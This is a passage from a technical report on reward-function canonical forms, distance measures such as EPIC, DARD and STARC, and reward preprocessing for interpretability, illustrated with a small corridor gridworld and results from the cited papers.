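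This changes how the rewards rank policies. Under the original reward, an agent that idles at A forever and an agent that steps to B and idles there both earn 0. They earn 0 and −1.05 under DARD, and about −1.03 and −0.9 under SRRD, so DARD ranks the first agent higher and SRRD ranks the second higher. Walking to G remains the best policy in both columns, but Skalse and colleagues warn that there is no general proof that DARD preserves the order of policies. They also note that applying DARD twice can give a different result from applying it once. In the corridor, a second application changes the entry for staying at A from 0 to 0.064.

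Both rules still give the same output for all shaped versions of a reward, which may be enough for comparing rewards. But an auditor who reads that output as the original reward could be misled about anything except the shaping.

### The smallest member of the class

Jenner and colleagues avoid both problems by defining the canonical form through a property that only one member of each shaping class has. In physics, the divergence of a field at a point measures how much more flows out than in. Their version for rewards compares the moves out of a state with the moves into it:

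div R(s) = (1/ν(s)) × [Σ over moves out of s of w × R − γ × Σ over moves into s of w × R]

The user has to choose positive weights w for the moves and ν for the states. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward is the sum of a shaping term and a unique reward with zero divergence everywhere. This zero-divergence reward is always in the same class as the original and has the smallest L2 norm in that class, meaning the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards. The calculation uses only allowed transitions.

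The corridor's divergence-free form is surprising. With equal weights, almost nothing remains of the reward for entering G:

| Move | Original | All moves weigh the same | Resting at G weighs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | −0.023 | −0.092 |
| A to B | 0 | −0.021 | −0.083 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.023 | −0.093 |
| B back to A | 0 | −0.026 | −0.103 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.009 | 0.037 |
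| Stay at G | 0 | 0.084 | 0.003 |

Squaring penalizes one large number more than many small ones. The original reward's sum of squares is 1, while the equal-weight form's is 0.009. The equal-weight form gives 0.084 for every step spent at G, worth 0.84 in total to an agent that stays there forever. The divergence at G is zero because the 0.084 for staying equals 0.9 times the sum of the rewards for moves into G, which are 0.084 for staying and 0.009 for arriving from elsewhere.

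This is arguably readable, since the largest number is for being at G and everything outside G is slightly negative. But the values depend heavily on the weights, as the last column shows. If staying at G is weighted a hundred times as much as any other move, as it might be in data from an agent that spends most of its time there, the step from B to G becomes the highest entry and staying at G drops to 0.003. Jenner and colleagues keep the weights explicit in their definitions because no choice is neutral when states and actions are continuous. Even a "uniform" weighting depends on the coordinates used to describe the states.

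In a small environment, finding this form means solving one linear equation per state. In larger ones, a neural network can learn the potential to subtract. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different purpose, reward-robust training, in which an agent learns to do well even when an imagined adversary picks the worst reward within some distance of the given one. Much of the adversary's search is wasted if it moves between rewards that differ only by shaping, since these rank all policies alike.

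In their smallest example, two actions lead to the same next state. Suppose the rewards are 0.9 and 0.6. Shaping adds the same amount to both, so only the difference of 0.3 matters. One rule might set the second reward to 0, giving 0.3 and 0. Another might centre the pair around 0, giving 0.15 and −0.15. Both are valid canonical forms, but the first looks like a bonus for one action, and the second like a bonus for one and a penalty for the other.

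Liu and colleagues represent each class by its smallest reward, using the same measure of size that limits the adversary. They train a potential to minimise that measure and subtract its shaping from the reward before each policy update. On a simulated walking robot with perturbed rewards, agents trained this way returned −188 on average, compared with −260 for agents trained on the unprocessed reward. Subtracting shaping to minimise the L2 norm gave −199, close enough to −188 that the error ranges overlap. Adding shaping with a random potential gave −226. When they put the removed shaping back a quarter at a time, performance fell at each step.

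These results support removing shaping before robust training, but the procedure wouldn't give an auditor a stable table to read. It refits the potential at each iteration on data from the current policy, so the representative can change as the agent learns.

### Advantages as canonical forms

The rule that Skalse and colleagues recommend as simple and general starts from a policy. Choose any policy π, calculate its value function V under the reward in question, and set

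C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the average is over the next states that the action can lead to. They call this value-adjusted levelling. The first and last terms together are the action value Q(s, a), so the whole expression is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the advantage of the action over π.

Neither potential shaping nor S′-redistribution changes an advantage, so the rule gives the same output for every reward function in the class. The rule is linear as long as the policy stays fixed. Its output is also in the class, because subtracting V(s) and adding γV(s′) is potential shaping with V as the potential, and averaging over outcomes is S′-redistribution.

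The choice of policy makes a big difference to the result:

| Move | Always stay | Pick a move at random | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.073 | −0.1 |
| B back to A | 0 | −0.193 | −0.19 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Stay at G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always stays where it is earns nothing in the corridor, so V is 0 everywhere and the rule returns the original reward. With the optimal policy, the rule returns the column of advantages shown at the start of the report. The random policy gives a result between these two, with the goal still visible but much fainter.

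Researchers who study algorithms for solving Markov decision processes independently arrived at the form in the last column. Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, call a process normal if its optimal values are all zero. They chose this form because it lets a solver find an optimal policy by picking an action with a reward of 0 in each state. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every shaping class contains exactly one such reward when rewards depend on the state and action. They also show that a reward is in normal form exactly when the highest reward available in every state is 0, which can be checked by eye.

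To prove uniqueness, suppose two normal rewards differ by shaping with some potential Φ. Both rewards are 0 for optimal actions, so γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) must also be 0 along the optimal policy. Each state's potential is therefore 0.9 times the average potential of the next state. For the state whose potential is furthest from zero, this is possible only if that potential is 0, so all potentials are 0 and the two rewards are identical.

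The normal form doesn't fit the definition in *STARC*, which requires a linear rule. This rule isn't linear because the optimal policy changes with the reward. If the corridor's reward for entering G were −1 instead of 1, the best policies would avoid G, the optimal values would all be 0, and the reward would already be in normal form. The rewards with 1 and −1 sum to 0 everywhere, but their normal forms don't.

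The normal form of the corridor gives an auditor a list of mistakes but no longer identifies the goal. The auditor could still find the goal by following the zeros from A to B to G, where they end, but this would be tedious in a building with a thousand rooms.

Baroncini and colleagues also show that every reward corresponds to exactly one pair of a normal reward and an optimal value function, which holds the information missing from the normal reward. In the corridor, the optimal values are 0.9, 1 and 0, and a reader can combine them with the normal reward to reconstruct the reward of 1 for entering G. From the normal reward alone, a reader can see which moves are wrong and by how much, but not how much the agent gains from the right ones.

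Calculating the normal form directly requires finding the optimal values, which is the problem that training is supposed to solve. Mustafin and colleagues propose algorithms that approach the normal form by repeatedly adjusting the reward, without estimating the value of any policy, but these are still methods for solving the task.

Value-adjusted levelling with a fixed policy requires less. Skalse and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict the values of a policy, such as a random one, and estimating the remaining average from sampled transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that evaluating a policy this way is iterative and can take about as much computation as learning one, which comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid. Some policies are easy to evaluate, though. If the agent can always stay put, the value of staying forever is the reward for one such step divided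 by 1 − γ.

Skalse and colleagues also say that the value function could come from a separate environment designed to make it easy to calculate. This works for potential shaping, which cancels under any dynamics, but S′-redistribution depends on the dynamics. In the example of the button and two lamps, a reward of +10 for green and −9 for the other lamp is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for either lamp when both lamps are equally likely. If green is 90% likely in the separate environment, pressing the button once is worth 8.1 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. Subtracting these values would give the two equivalent rewards different forms.

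Even with the right dynamics, an auditor may not want the averaging. If the chosen policy presses the button, the canonical form is 0 for both lamps, and the 19-point gap between them disappears. Skalse and colleagues also test a version without the average, R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′). It removes only potential shaping and gives 9.5 for green and −9.5 for red. This version suits an auditor who is worried about what an agent would do if someone rewired the button.

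### Deciding which reward is zero

In inverse reinforcement learning, a canonical form settles which of the rewards that fit the demonstrations to report. Economists who study people's choices have long set the reward of a reference action to 0, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the practice. The researcher chooses a reference distribution μ over the actions in each state and a number g(s), and requires that

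Σ over a of μ(a | s) × R(s, a) = g(s)

This fixes the average reward in each state. If μ puts all its weight on one action, that action becomes the reference, which can differ between states. If μ is uniform and g is 0, the rewards in each state add up to 0.

The paper proves that exactly one member of the class satisfies the requirement. To find it, one subtracts g(s) from any member, calculates the advantage of each action over the policy μ, and adds g(s) back. When g is 0, the result is the advantage, so the economists' convention and value-adjusted levelling are the same rule for rewards of this kind. Setting the reward for staying put to 0 is the same as levelling with the policy "always stay".

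The function g can be based on real data. In medicine, for example, a researcher might have records of how patients in each condition fared under standard care. If μ describes standard care and g(s) is the average recorded outcome for patients in condition s, the canonical form is anchored to measured outcomes. The method also works when actions are continuous or no single action is a natural reference.

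If the anchor is wrong, the form is still unique but its numbers are misleading. Suppose the corridor's reward also includes a penalty of 0.05 for each step the agent stays at A. The reward now has two non-zero entries, and both are easy to understand. Levelling with "always stay" sets the penalty for staying to 0, but adds a bonus of 0.5 for going from A to B and a penalty of 0.45 for going back. An auditor would see an apparent incentive to reach B and not retreat, with no sign of the penalty for staying. Setting g(A) to −0.05 would restore the original table, but the auditor would need to know about that penalty already to choose this value.

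The rules, from EPIC's averages to the economists' reference action, all produce a unique canonical form, but none of them selects for readability, so whether a person can understand the result is left to chance.

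## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Today, canonical forms are mainly used to compare reward functions. Potential shaping doesn't change a reward function's canonical form, so any difference between two canonical forms must come from something else. A reward distance summarizes that difference as a single number. Someone with a trusted reward function can then check a learned one against it without training an agent on either.

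### From canonical forms to a distance

A distance between two reward functions has to remove scale before comparing their canonical forms. Without this step, doubling every reward creates a large difference even though behaviour is unchanged. Skalse and colleagues also point out that two reward functions with tiny values can be almost equal and still rank policies in opposite orders, because one may be the negative of the other.

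EPIC, the method of Gleave and colleagues, does this with the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and it stays the same if someone multiplies a list by a positive number or adds a constant to it. The Pearson distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

EPIC applies this formula to the canonical forms of the two reward functions. The distance is 0 if one form is a positive multiple of the other, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if one is a negative multiple of the other.

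The table compares the corridor's reward with four alternatives. It gives equal weight to all nine pairs of states, as in the earlier calculation of EPIC's canonical form:

| Reward compared with the corridor's own | Pearson distance without canonical forms | EPIC distance | Best policy from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped with potentials −2, −1, 0 | 0.49 | 0 | Walk to G |
| Bonus of 0.05 for A to B | 0.02 | 0.02 | Walk to G |
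| Bonus of 0.5 for A to B | 0.24 | 0.23 | Shuttle between A and B forever |
| Penalty of 5 for B to A | 0.59 | 0.41 | Walk to G |

Without canonical forms, the harmless shaped version appears twice as far from the original as the version with the bonus that stops the agent from ever reaching G.

Skalse and colleagues generalise the procedure into a recipe they call STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). It has three ingredients: a canonical form c, a measure of size n, and a measure of distance m. The distance between two rewards is

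d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

A reward whose canonical form is zero everywhere stays at zero. In the corridor, levelling with the policy "always stay" changes neither the original reward nor the version with a bonus of 0.5. The original has a single entry of 1. The other has entries of 0.5 and 1, which become 0.447 and 0.894 after division by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The L2 distance between the two rewards is then 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 2.

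EPIC has the same structure, since the Pearson distance is half of a weighted L2 distance between the scaled forms. But it isn't a STARC metric, because its canonical form removes potential shaping but not S'-redistribution.

### What EPIC's bound guarantees

A distance is useful only if it says something about behaviour. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

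regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K describes how well the test data cover what the agents will do. If K is 10, then at every step, each transition is at most ten times as likely under either best policy as in the data. The bound applies in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, even an untested one, if the coverage condition holds there.

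The theorem's bound on regret is very loose. In the corridor, K is 9, ‖R‖ is 1/3 and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so the bound is 480 times the distance. For the bonus of 0.5, the bound is about 110, but an agent that starts at A can't lose more than 0.9. The bound only rules out any possible loss when the distance is below 0.002. The theorem does prove that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does.

A larger distance doesn't always mean a larger loss. The penalty of 5 is at a distance of 0.41, but an optimal agent loses nothing with it, whereas the same agent loses everything with the bonus of 0.5, which is at only 0.23. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. For example, if the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies have the same return and no reward can lead to regret.

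### How well the distance predicts training

One test of EPIC uses a three-by-three grid and two rewards called Path and Cliff. If the agent's moves always succeed, both rewards have the same best policy, which goes through the middle row. Someone who trained an agent on each and watched the results could conclude that the rewards were equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters if the agent can slip, because the best policy for Cliff then goes through the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid squares with a penalty of 4.

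The distance also takes little time to compute. On a task where an agent accelerates along a line towards a target, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards took over four hours.

Gleave and colleagues then tested learned rewards in PointMaze, where a simulated point has to get around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards in four ways: by regression on the true reward's values, from preference comparisons, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations. They measured each reward's distance from the true one on three sets of data, trained new agents on it, and repeated the training in a maze with the wall in a different place. They also included a reward called Mirage, which they built to defeat the measure:

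| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

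Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2 and −6.6. For the four learned rewards, the distance separates the good from the bad on every data set and for the changed maze. It is less reliable for small differences. For example, the preference reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was, but its agents did better in the changed maze.

The two AIRL rewards would have passed the usual check, because the agents that AIRL trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. McKinney and colleagues later found similar failures with rewards learned from preferences.

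Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal almost never does. On data from either one, Mirage has a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than any learned reward has. The mixture policy switches between the two at random, so it often gets around the wall and then strays from the goal. On data from the mixture, Mirage's distance rises to 0.397.

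Gleave and colleagues comment that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including training an agent, can judge it only on the transitions in the test. In this case, though, training did expose the flaw: the agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, because an agent that maximizes reward will tend to find places where the reward is too high. A fixed data set does not search for such places, so an auditor who relies on distances has to choose data that cover the places an agent might reach while maximizing reward.

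The data can also be too narrow to judge any reward. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random agent to a small square that didn't contain the goal, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, above the preference reward's 0.463.

### Learned rewards and impossible moves

Wulfe and colleagues used two simulated tasks to test how much EPIC's use of impossible transitions matters for learned rewards. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, it moves a robot arm to a target.

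They first built an artificial reward that was a shaped version of the true one for every possible move and random noise for every impossible move. In Bouncing Balls, its distance from the true reward was 0.642 under EPIC and 0 under DARD, their own measure. They then fitted a neural network to the shaped reward by regression. Agents trained on the network did as well as agents trained on the shaped reward itself, but the network's distance from the true reward was 0.690 under EPIC and 0.028 under DARD. When they trained the network on impossible moves too, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014, which confirms that the network's outputs on those moves had caused the high EPIC distance.

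In Reacher, EPIC wrongly rated a reward learned from preferences as slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165) than one learned by regression (0.182). Agents trained on the first earned a return of 33, while those trained on the second earned 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, but that gap is small for such a large difference in performance.

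DARD needs a model of the environment and assumes that the environment won't change much after the test. A learned model worked nearly as well as the true one in most of these comparisons. Wulfe and colleagues warn against using DARD where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as with a robot that moves in tiny time steps and gets more reward the closer it is to a target. DARD compares each transition's reward with those of nearby transitions, so if these hardly differ, it ends up comparing noise.

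### The dispute over worst-case regret

Skalse and colleagues show that a bound similar to EPIC's holds for any two policies, not only the best ones, but they argue that EPIC's guarantee measures loss against the wrong quantity. EPIC's bound grows with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even if the agent's choices make little difference to the agent's return.

In the example of the button and the two lamps, suppose one reward gives 1,000 for green and −999 for red, and another gives 999 and −1,000. Each lamp is equally likely, and walking away earns 0. Pressing earns 0.5 on average under the first reward and −0.5 under the second, so the best choice is to press under the first and walk away under the second, even though their EPIC distance is below 0.001. An agent that follows the second reward therefore loses all the return available under the first. This is consistent with EPIC's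 bound, because a loss of 0.5 is tiny compared with rewards near 1,000.

Skalse and colleagues therefore compare each loss with the range between the best and worst policies' returns under the true reward. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's return under the true reward and the other reward. A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as policy π₁,

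J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The distance d is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies meeting the same condition, the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A small distance therefore rules out a large loss when d is sound, and a large distance means that a loss is possible when d is complete.

The corridor's penalty of 5 for turning back shows what the second condition adds. Moving from the hesitant policy to idling at A during training would increase the return under the penalised reward, but the true return would fall by 84% of the range. A positive distance is therefore a fair warning here if training might stop short of the best policy.

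Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete, and that its distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Any two distances with both properties can differ only by constant factors, so in that sense there is little left to improve. But the theorems show only that the constants U and L exist, so an auditor who obtains a distance of 0.1 can't convert it into a percentage of return without working out these constants for that environment.

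An advantage of EPIC is that it requires no knowledge of the dynamics. The two lamp rewards lead to different choices only if the chance of green is within about 0.03 percentage points of 50%. If someone rewires the button so that green comes up 90% of the time, pressing is worth 800.1 under one reward and 799.1 under the other, and is the better choice under both. EPIC's tiny distance is therefore right for nearly all environments, although it is misleading for the original one. A STARC distance is accurate for the environment it was computed for, but may be wrong if the dynamics change.

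Skalse and colleagues don't see this as a serious limitation. Anyone who plans to use a reward in a new environment can calculate the distance with that environment's dynamics, and value-adjusted levelling needs only samples from the environment. This works for an auditor who can run the new environment, but it doesn't help one who is worried about unforeseen changes, for whom EPIC's independence from the dynamics is an advantage.

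### Testing the distances against regret

To compare the measures in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and uncertain outcomes, and drew 49,152 pairs of rewards. For each pair, they calculated the regret between the best policies and checked how well 223 different measures tracked it:

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
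| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, using levelling and the L2 norm | 0.856 |
| STARC, using levelling and the L1 norm | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. The choice of norm can matter more than the choice of canonical form. One combination of norms based on the largest single entry cut the correlation for EPIC's canonical form from 0.778 to 0.052. When both used the same norms, levelling did better than EPIC's form in 40 of 42 combinations.

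The test suits STARC because it measures regret under the same dynamics that the levelling uses. Averaging over outcomes should also help, since actions in these environments have uncertain outcomes. A test of what EPIC was designed for would measure regret after the dynamics had changed.

Larger environments bring a different problem. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the values and averages from samples. They compared the true reward with four others, using L2 distances on a scale from 0 to 2:

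| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The true reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| The true reward with a second, lesser target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The first distance should be 0, because the rewards are equivalent, and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute differences, so errors in either direction make it larger instead of cancelling. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards, and the order is as expected. But it is a serious drawback for an auditor with a single learned reward, because a distance of 0.90 could mean that the reward is faulty or that it is perfect and the distance comes from estimation error. Before interpreting the distance, the auditor would have to shape the trusted reward at random, measure its distance from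 the original and use the result as the zero point.

### Sparse data and noise

An auditor often has only a log of transitions and their rewards. For this case, Nyanhongo and colleagues tested their measure, SRRD, on a 20-by-20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls. They took a reward function and a shaped copy of it, sampled transitions from each with a randomly moving agent, and calculated the distance between the two, which should be 0. They varied the amount of data from 1 to 2,000 runs of the agent and averaged 200 trials at each setting.

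SRRD's distance approached 0 with the least data, DARD's needed more, and EPIC's needed the most. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the sample covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, however long the agent ran. In that setting, EPIC did hardly better than a Pearson distance with no canonical form, while SRRD did much better.

Canonical forms helped only when shaping was the main difference between the two rewards. In another grid test, Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise to the shaped copy. When the noise was no larger than the biggest reward, SRRD still led, but by less. When the noise was up to five times that size, all the measures gave about the same result as the raw Pearson distance. This is partly appropriate, since noise that large makes the rewards truly different and they shouldn't be measured as equivalent. But learned rewards always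 contain some error that isn't shaping, so the benefit of removing the shaping depends on how large that error is.

SRRD has a regret bound like EPIC's, with a factor of 32 instead of 16. The proof requires SRRD's canonical form to be equivalent to the original reward, which it wasn't in the corridor.

### What an auditor can do with a distance

The most direct use of these distances is to check a learned reward against a reference. Yu and colleagues recommend using distances when a data set already contains true rewards, because the check then needs no training. When the true reward is hard to consult, for example because each value requires an expert's judgement, Gleave and colleagues suggest consulting it once to build a stand-in. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward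 is within 0.15 of the true reward.

Theorists also use distances to judge methods before anyone runs them. Skalse and Abate use STARC metrics to work out how inaccurate a model of human behaviour can be before the rewards inferred with it are badly wrong.

Outside benchmarks, there is rarely a correct reward function to compare against. Gleave and colleagues propose grouping rewards from different methods or data by distance, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. An auditor could then examine one member closely and extend some of the conclusions to the rest. This approach works best if the methods make independent mistakes. Five networks fitted to the same biased comparisons would probably learn similar wrong rewards and so form a tight group.

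Nyanhongo and colleagues tested grouping in a different form. They inferred rewards from the behaviour of several agents, then tried to identify which agent a new reward came from by looking at the nearest known rewards. They ran 28 combinations of task and type of reward, with data ranging from robot demonstrations to hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than the raw Pearson distance in all 28, and than EPIC in 22. Accuracy rose from 52.5% with the raw distance to 78.3% with SRRD for one set of rewards from a drone combat simulation, but only from 72.3% to 74.8% for one set from the video game StarCraft II.

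An auditor can't tell from these distances what behaviour a reward encourages. They couldn't infer from a distance of 0.23 from the corridor's reward that the agent will shuttle between A and B, or identify the spot behind the wall from Mirage's 0.397. Two rewards can be equally far from the reference for unrelated reasons. The auditor could list the transitions where the canonical forms differ most, but those entries are as hard to interpret as the forms themselves. In the corridor, for example, a bonus of 0.5 on one move changes all nine entries of EPIC's canonical form. To find out what the learned reward encourages, someone still has to read a version of it, and the distance doesn't help them choose a readable one.

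## Searching a class for its simplest member

A canonical form comes from a fixed rule, and the rule takes no account of whether anyone can read the result. Reward preprocessing, the method of Jenner and Gleave, makes readability the goal. The user chooses a cost J that stands for how hard a reward is to read, and a program searches the equivalence class for the reward with the lowest cost:

r′ = the reward r̂ with the smallest J(r̂), among all r̂ equivalent to r

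Here r is the reward under inspection. The user has to decide what counts as equivalent and what counts as simple.

Jenner and Gleave treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. They suggest adding S′-redistribution if the reward will be used in only one environment. They leave out positive scaling because a plot can show rewards of any size. Leaving it out also stops the search from shrinking the reward towards zero everywhere, since their sparsity costs fall when every number shrinks.

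A class that is too broad causes similar trouble. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider all rewards under which each of several imperfect demonstrators comes within a stated amount of the best policy. A constant reward always qualifies, because it makes every policy equally good. Kim and colleagues see degenerate or sparse rewards in this set as a problem, since they may not separate the demonstrated behaviour from worse behaviour. If "equivalent" meant only "makes walking to G optimal", the simplest reward for the corridor would be zero everywhere. Potential shaping rules this out because it preserves the differences between policies' returns.

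### Gradient descent on a potential

Every reward in the class is r plus the shaping term of some potential, so the program only has to search over potentials. In a small environment the potential is a table with one number per state. In a larger one it is a neural network Φ_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The program repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of transitions and look up the reward r(s, a, s′) of each.
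2. Add γΦ_θ(s′) − Φ_θ(s) to each reward and calculate the cost of the results.
3. Adjust θ slightly in the direction that lowers the cost.

The corridor shaped with potentials −2, −1 and 0 has rewards of 0.2, 1.1, 0.1, −0.8, 2 and 0. Suppose the cost is the sum of their absolute values, which is 4.2, and the program starts with a new potential of 0 everywhere and keeps G at 0. Raising the potential of A lowers the rewards for staying at A and for leaving it, and brings the −0.8 reward for returning to A closer to zero, so the cost falls by 2 per unit. Lowering the potential of B reduces the cost by 0.8 per unit. A step of a tenth of these amounts raises A's potential by 0.2 and lowers B's by 0.08, which reduces the cost to 3.74.

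The parameters θ appear only in the shaping terms, so the program can treat r as a black box that returns a number for each transition. Preprocessing can therefore handle a neural network, a hand-written program or a table, regardless of the method that produced it. Only the cost function and the potential need to be differentiable, meaning that the program can compute how a small change in θ would affect them.

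### Sparse rewards and smooth rewards

Jenner and Gleave try two notions of simplicity. A sparse reward is zero for most transitions, so a reader can concentrate on the few exceptions. A smooth reward changes little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow its trend over time. The costs are

J_sparse = E[f(r(s, a, s′))]

J_smooth = E[f(r(s₀, a₀, s₁) − r(s₁, a₁, s₂))]

where f(x) is either |x|, which gives the L1 version, or log(1 + |x|), which gives the logarithmic version. In gridworlds, the average runs over all possible transitions with equal weight. In continuous tasks, it runs over sampled transitions from the same distribution that supplies the plots.

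The most literal measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero rewards, but gradient descent can't use it. Reducing a reward from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient there is zero. Learned reward functions also contain noise, so they are rarely exactly equivalent to one with many zeros.

The L1 cost avoids both problems but depends on the size of the numbers. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization*, illustrate the difference with a puzzle that has three unknowns and two equations:

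2x + y + z = 1

x + y + 2z = 1

The sparsest solution is x = 0, y = 1, z = 0, which has one non-zero entry and an L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of 1. The solution x = 1/3, y = 0, z = 1/3 has two non-zero entries but an L1 norm of only 2/3, so minimising the L1 norm gives the less sparse solution.

Candès and colleagues recommend a logarithmic penalty, log(|x| + ε), which comes closer to counting nonzero entries as ε shrinks. Jenner and Gleave's logarithm corresponds to ε = 1, which is far from counting. With ε = 1, the penalty for an entry of 1 is about seven times the penalty for an entry of 0.1, compared with ten times under L1. With ε = 0.01, and the penalty shifted so that an entry of 0 has no penalty, the ratio is only about two.

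Sparsity and smoothness don't capture everything that makes a reward readable. A reward that takes one value in one half of a building and another value in the other half is easy to understand, even if neither value is zero. Jenner and Gleave therefore treat a low value of each cost as sufficient for readability but not necessary. They propose minimising several costs separately and showing the reader all the results, with the lowest-cost ones first if the costs are on comparable scales. The right cost also depends on the display. For a saliency map, which highlights the inputs that most affect a network's output, they suggest making the gradients sparse instead of the rewards.

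### Four readings of the corridor

The corridor is small enough to compare candidates by hand. These four rewards are all shaped versions of one another, and the costs are sums over the six possible moves:

| Reading | Potential at A, B and G | L1 cost | Logarithmic cost | Non-zero rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching G | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −0.1 per step until G | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 4 |
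| The optimal advantages | 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 0.111 per step in G | 0, 0, −1.111 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 1 |

In the second reading, the step into G earns 1 − 1 = 0 and each of the four moves ending in A or B earns −0.1. A reader would probably take these rewards to mean "hurry up". The third reading is the familiar list of mistakes.

The last reading has the lowest L1 cost of any shaped version. Its potential cancels the reward for entering G, since 1 + 0.9 × (−1.111) = 0, and adds a reward of 0.111 for each step the agent then spends at G. The discounted sum of these later rewards is 1.111 when the first one arrives, or 1 at the step into G. This only works if the agent stays at G after arriving. If G is a terminal state, its potential has to be 0, and an agent whose episode ended on arrival would earn no reward under this reading.

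With G's potential fixed at 0, the lowest L1 cost is 0.38, so a search that minimises this cost will return exactly the optimal advantages. The original reward, which specifies the agent's goal in one entry, has an L1 cost more than twice as high. Jenner and Gleave's logarithmic cost ranks the four readings in the same order. Counting non-zero entries instead ties the two statements of the goal for first, followed by the advantages and then the step penalty.

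A logarithm with a smaller ε would correct the ranking. Once ε falls below about 0.1, the original reward has the lowest cost of all versions with G's potential at 0. But Candès and colleagues warn that a small ε makes the search more likely to get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change raises the cost although a better solution exists elsewhere. In the corridor with ε = 0.01, a search that starts from a potential of 0 gets stuck there if the reward under inspection already consists of the optimal advantages. Candès and colleagues also recommend starting from the L1 solution, which in this case is the same list of mistakes.

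Which version has the lowest L1 cost also depends on the length of the corridor. The plainly stated goal has an L1 cost of 1 however many rooms there are, while each extra room adds mistakes to the list. The advantages have an L1 cost of 0.86 with four rooms before G and 1.06 with five, at which point the original reward has the lowest L1 cost of any version with G's potential at 0. Minimizing the L1 cost is therefore most likely to hide the goal when the agent has few ways to go wrong.

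The smoothness cost adds up the differences in reward across the corridor's twelve pairs of consecutive moves. It is 3 for the original, 0.86 for the advantages and 0.2 for the penalty of 0.1 per step. The lowest possible total is 0.111. Two rewards that reach it are a penalty of 0.111 for every step the agent takes from A or B, including the step into G, and the reward of 0.111 per step in G. They have the same cost because they differ by a constant, and adding the same number to every reward leaves the differences unchanged.

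When G is terminal, a reader who saw only the sparse result would find three small penalties and no sign of a goal. The smooth result gives a constant penalty for every step outside G, which would make the purpose of those three penalties clear.

### What the search recovered

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on 10-by-10 gridworlds, where they could plot the whole reward. Each square in their plots has a circle for staying and four triangles, one for leaving in each direction, so each plot shows 460 numbers. In the Goal world, the reward is 1 at a square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. In the Path world, the reward encourages a diagonal route to the goal.

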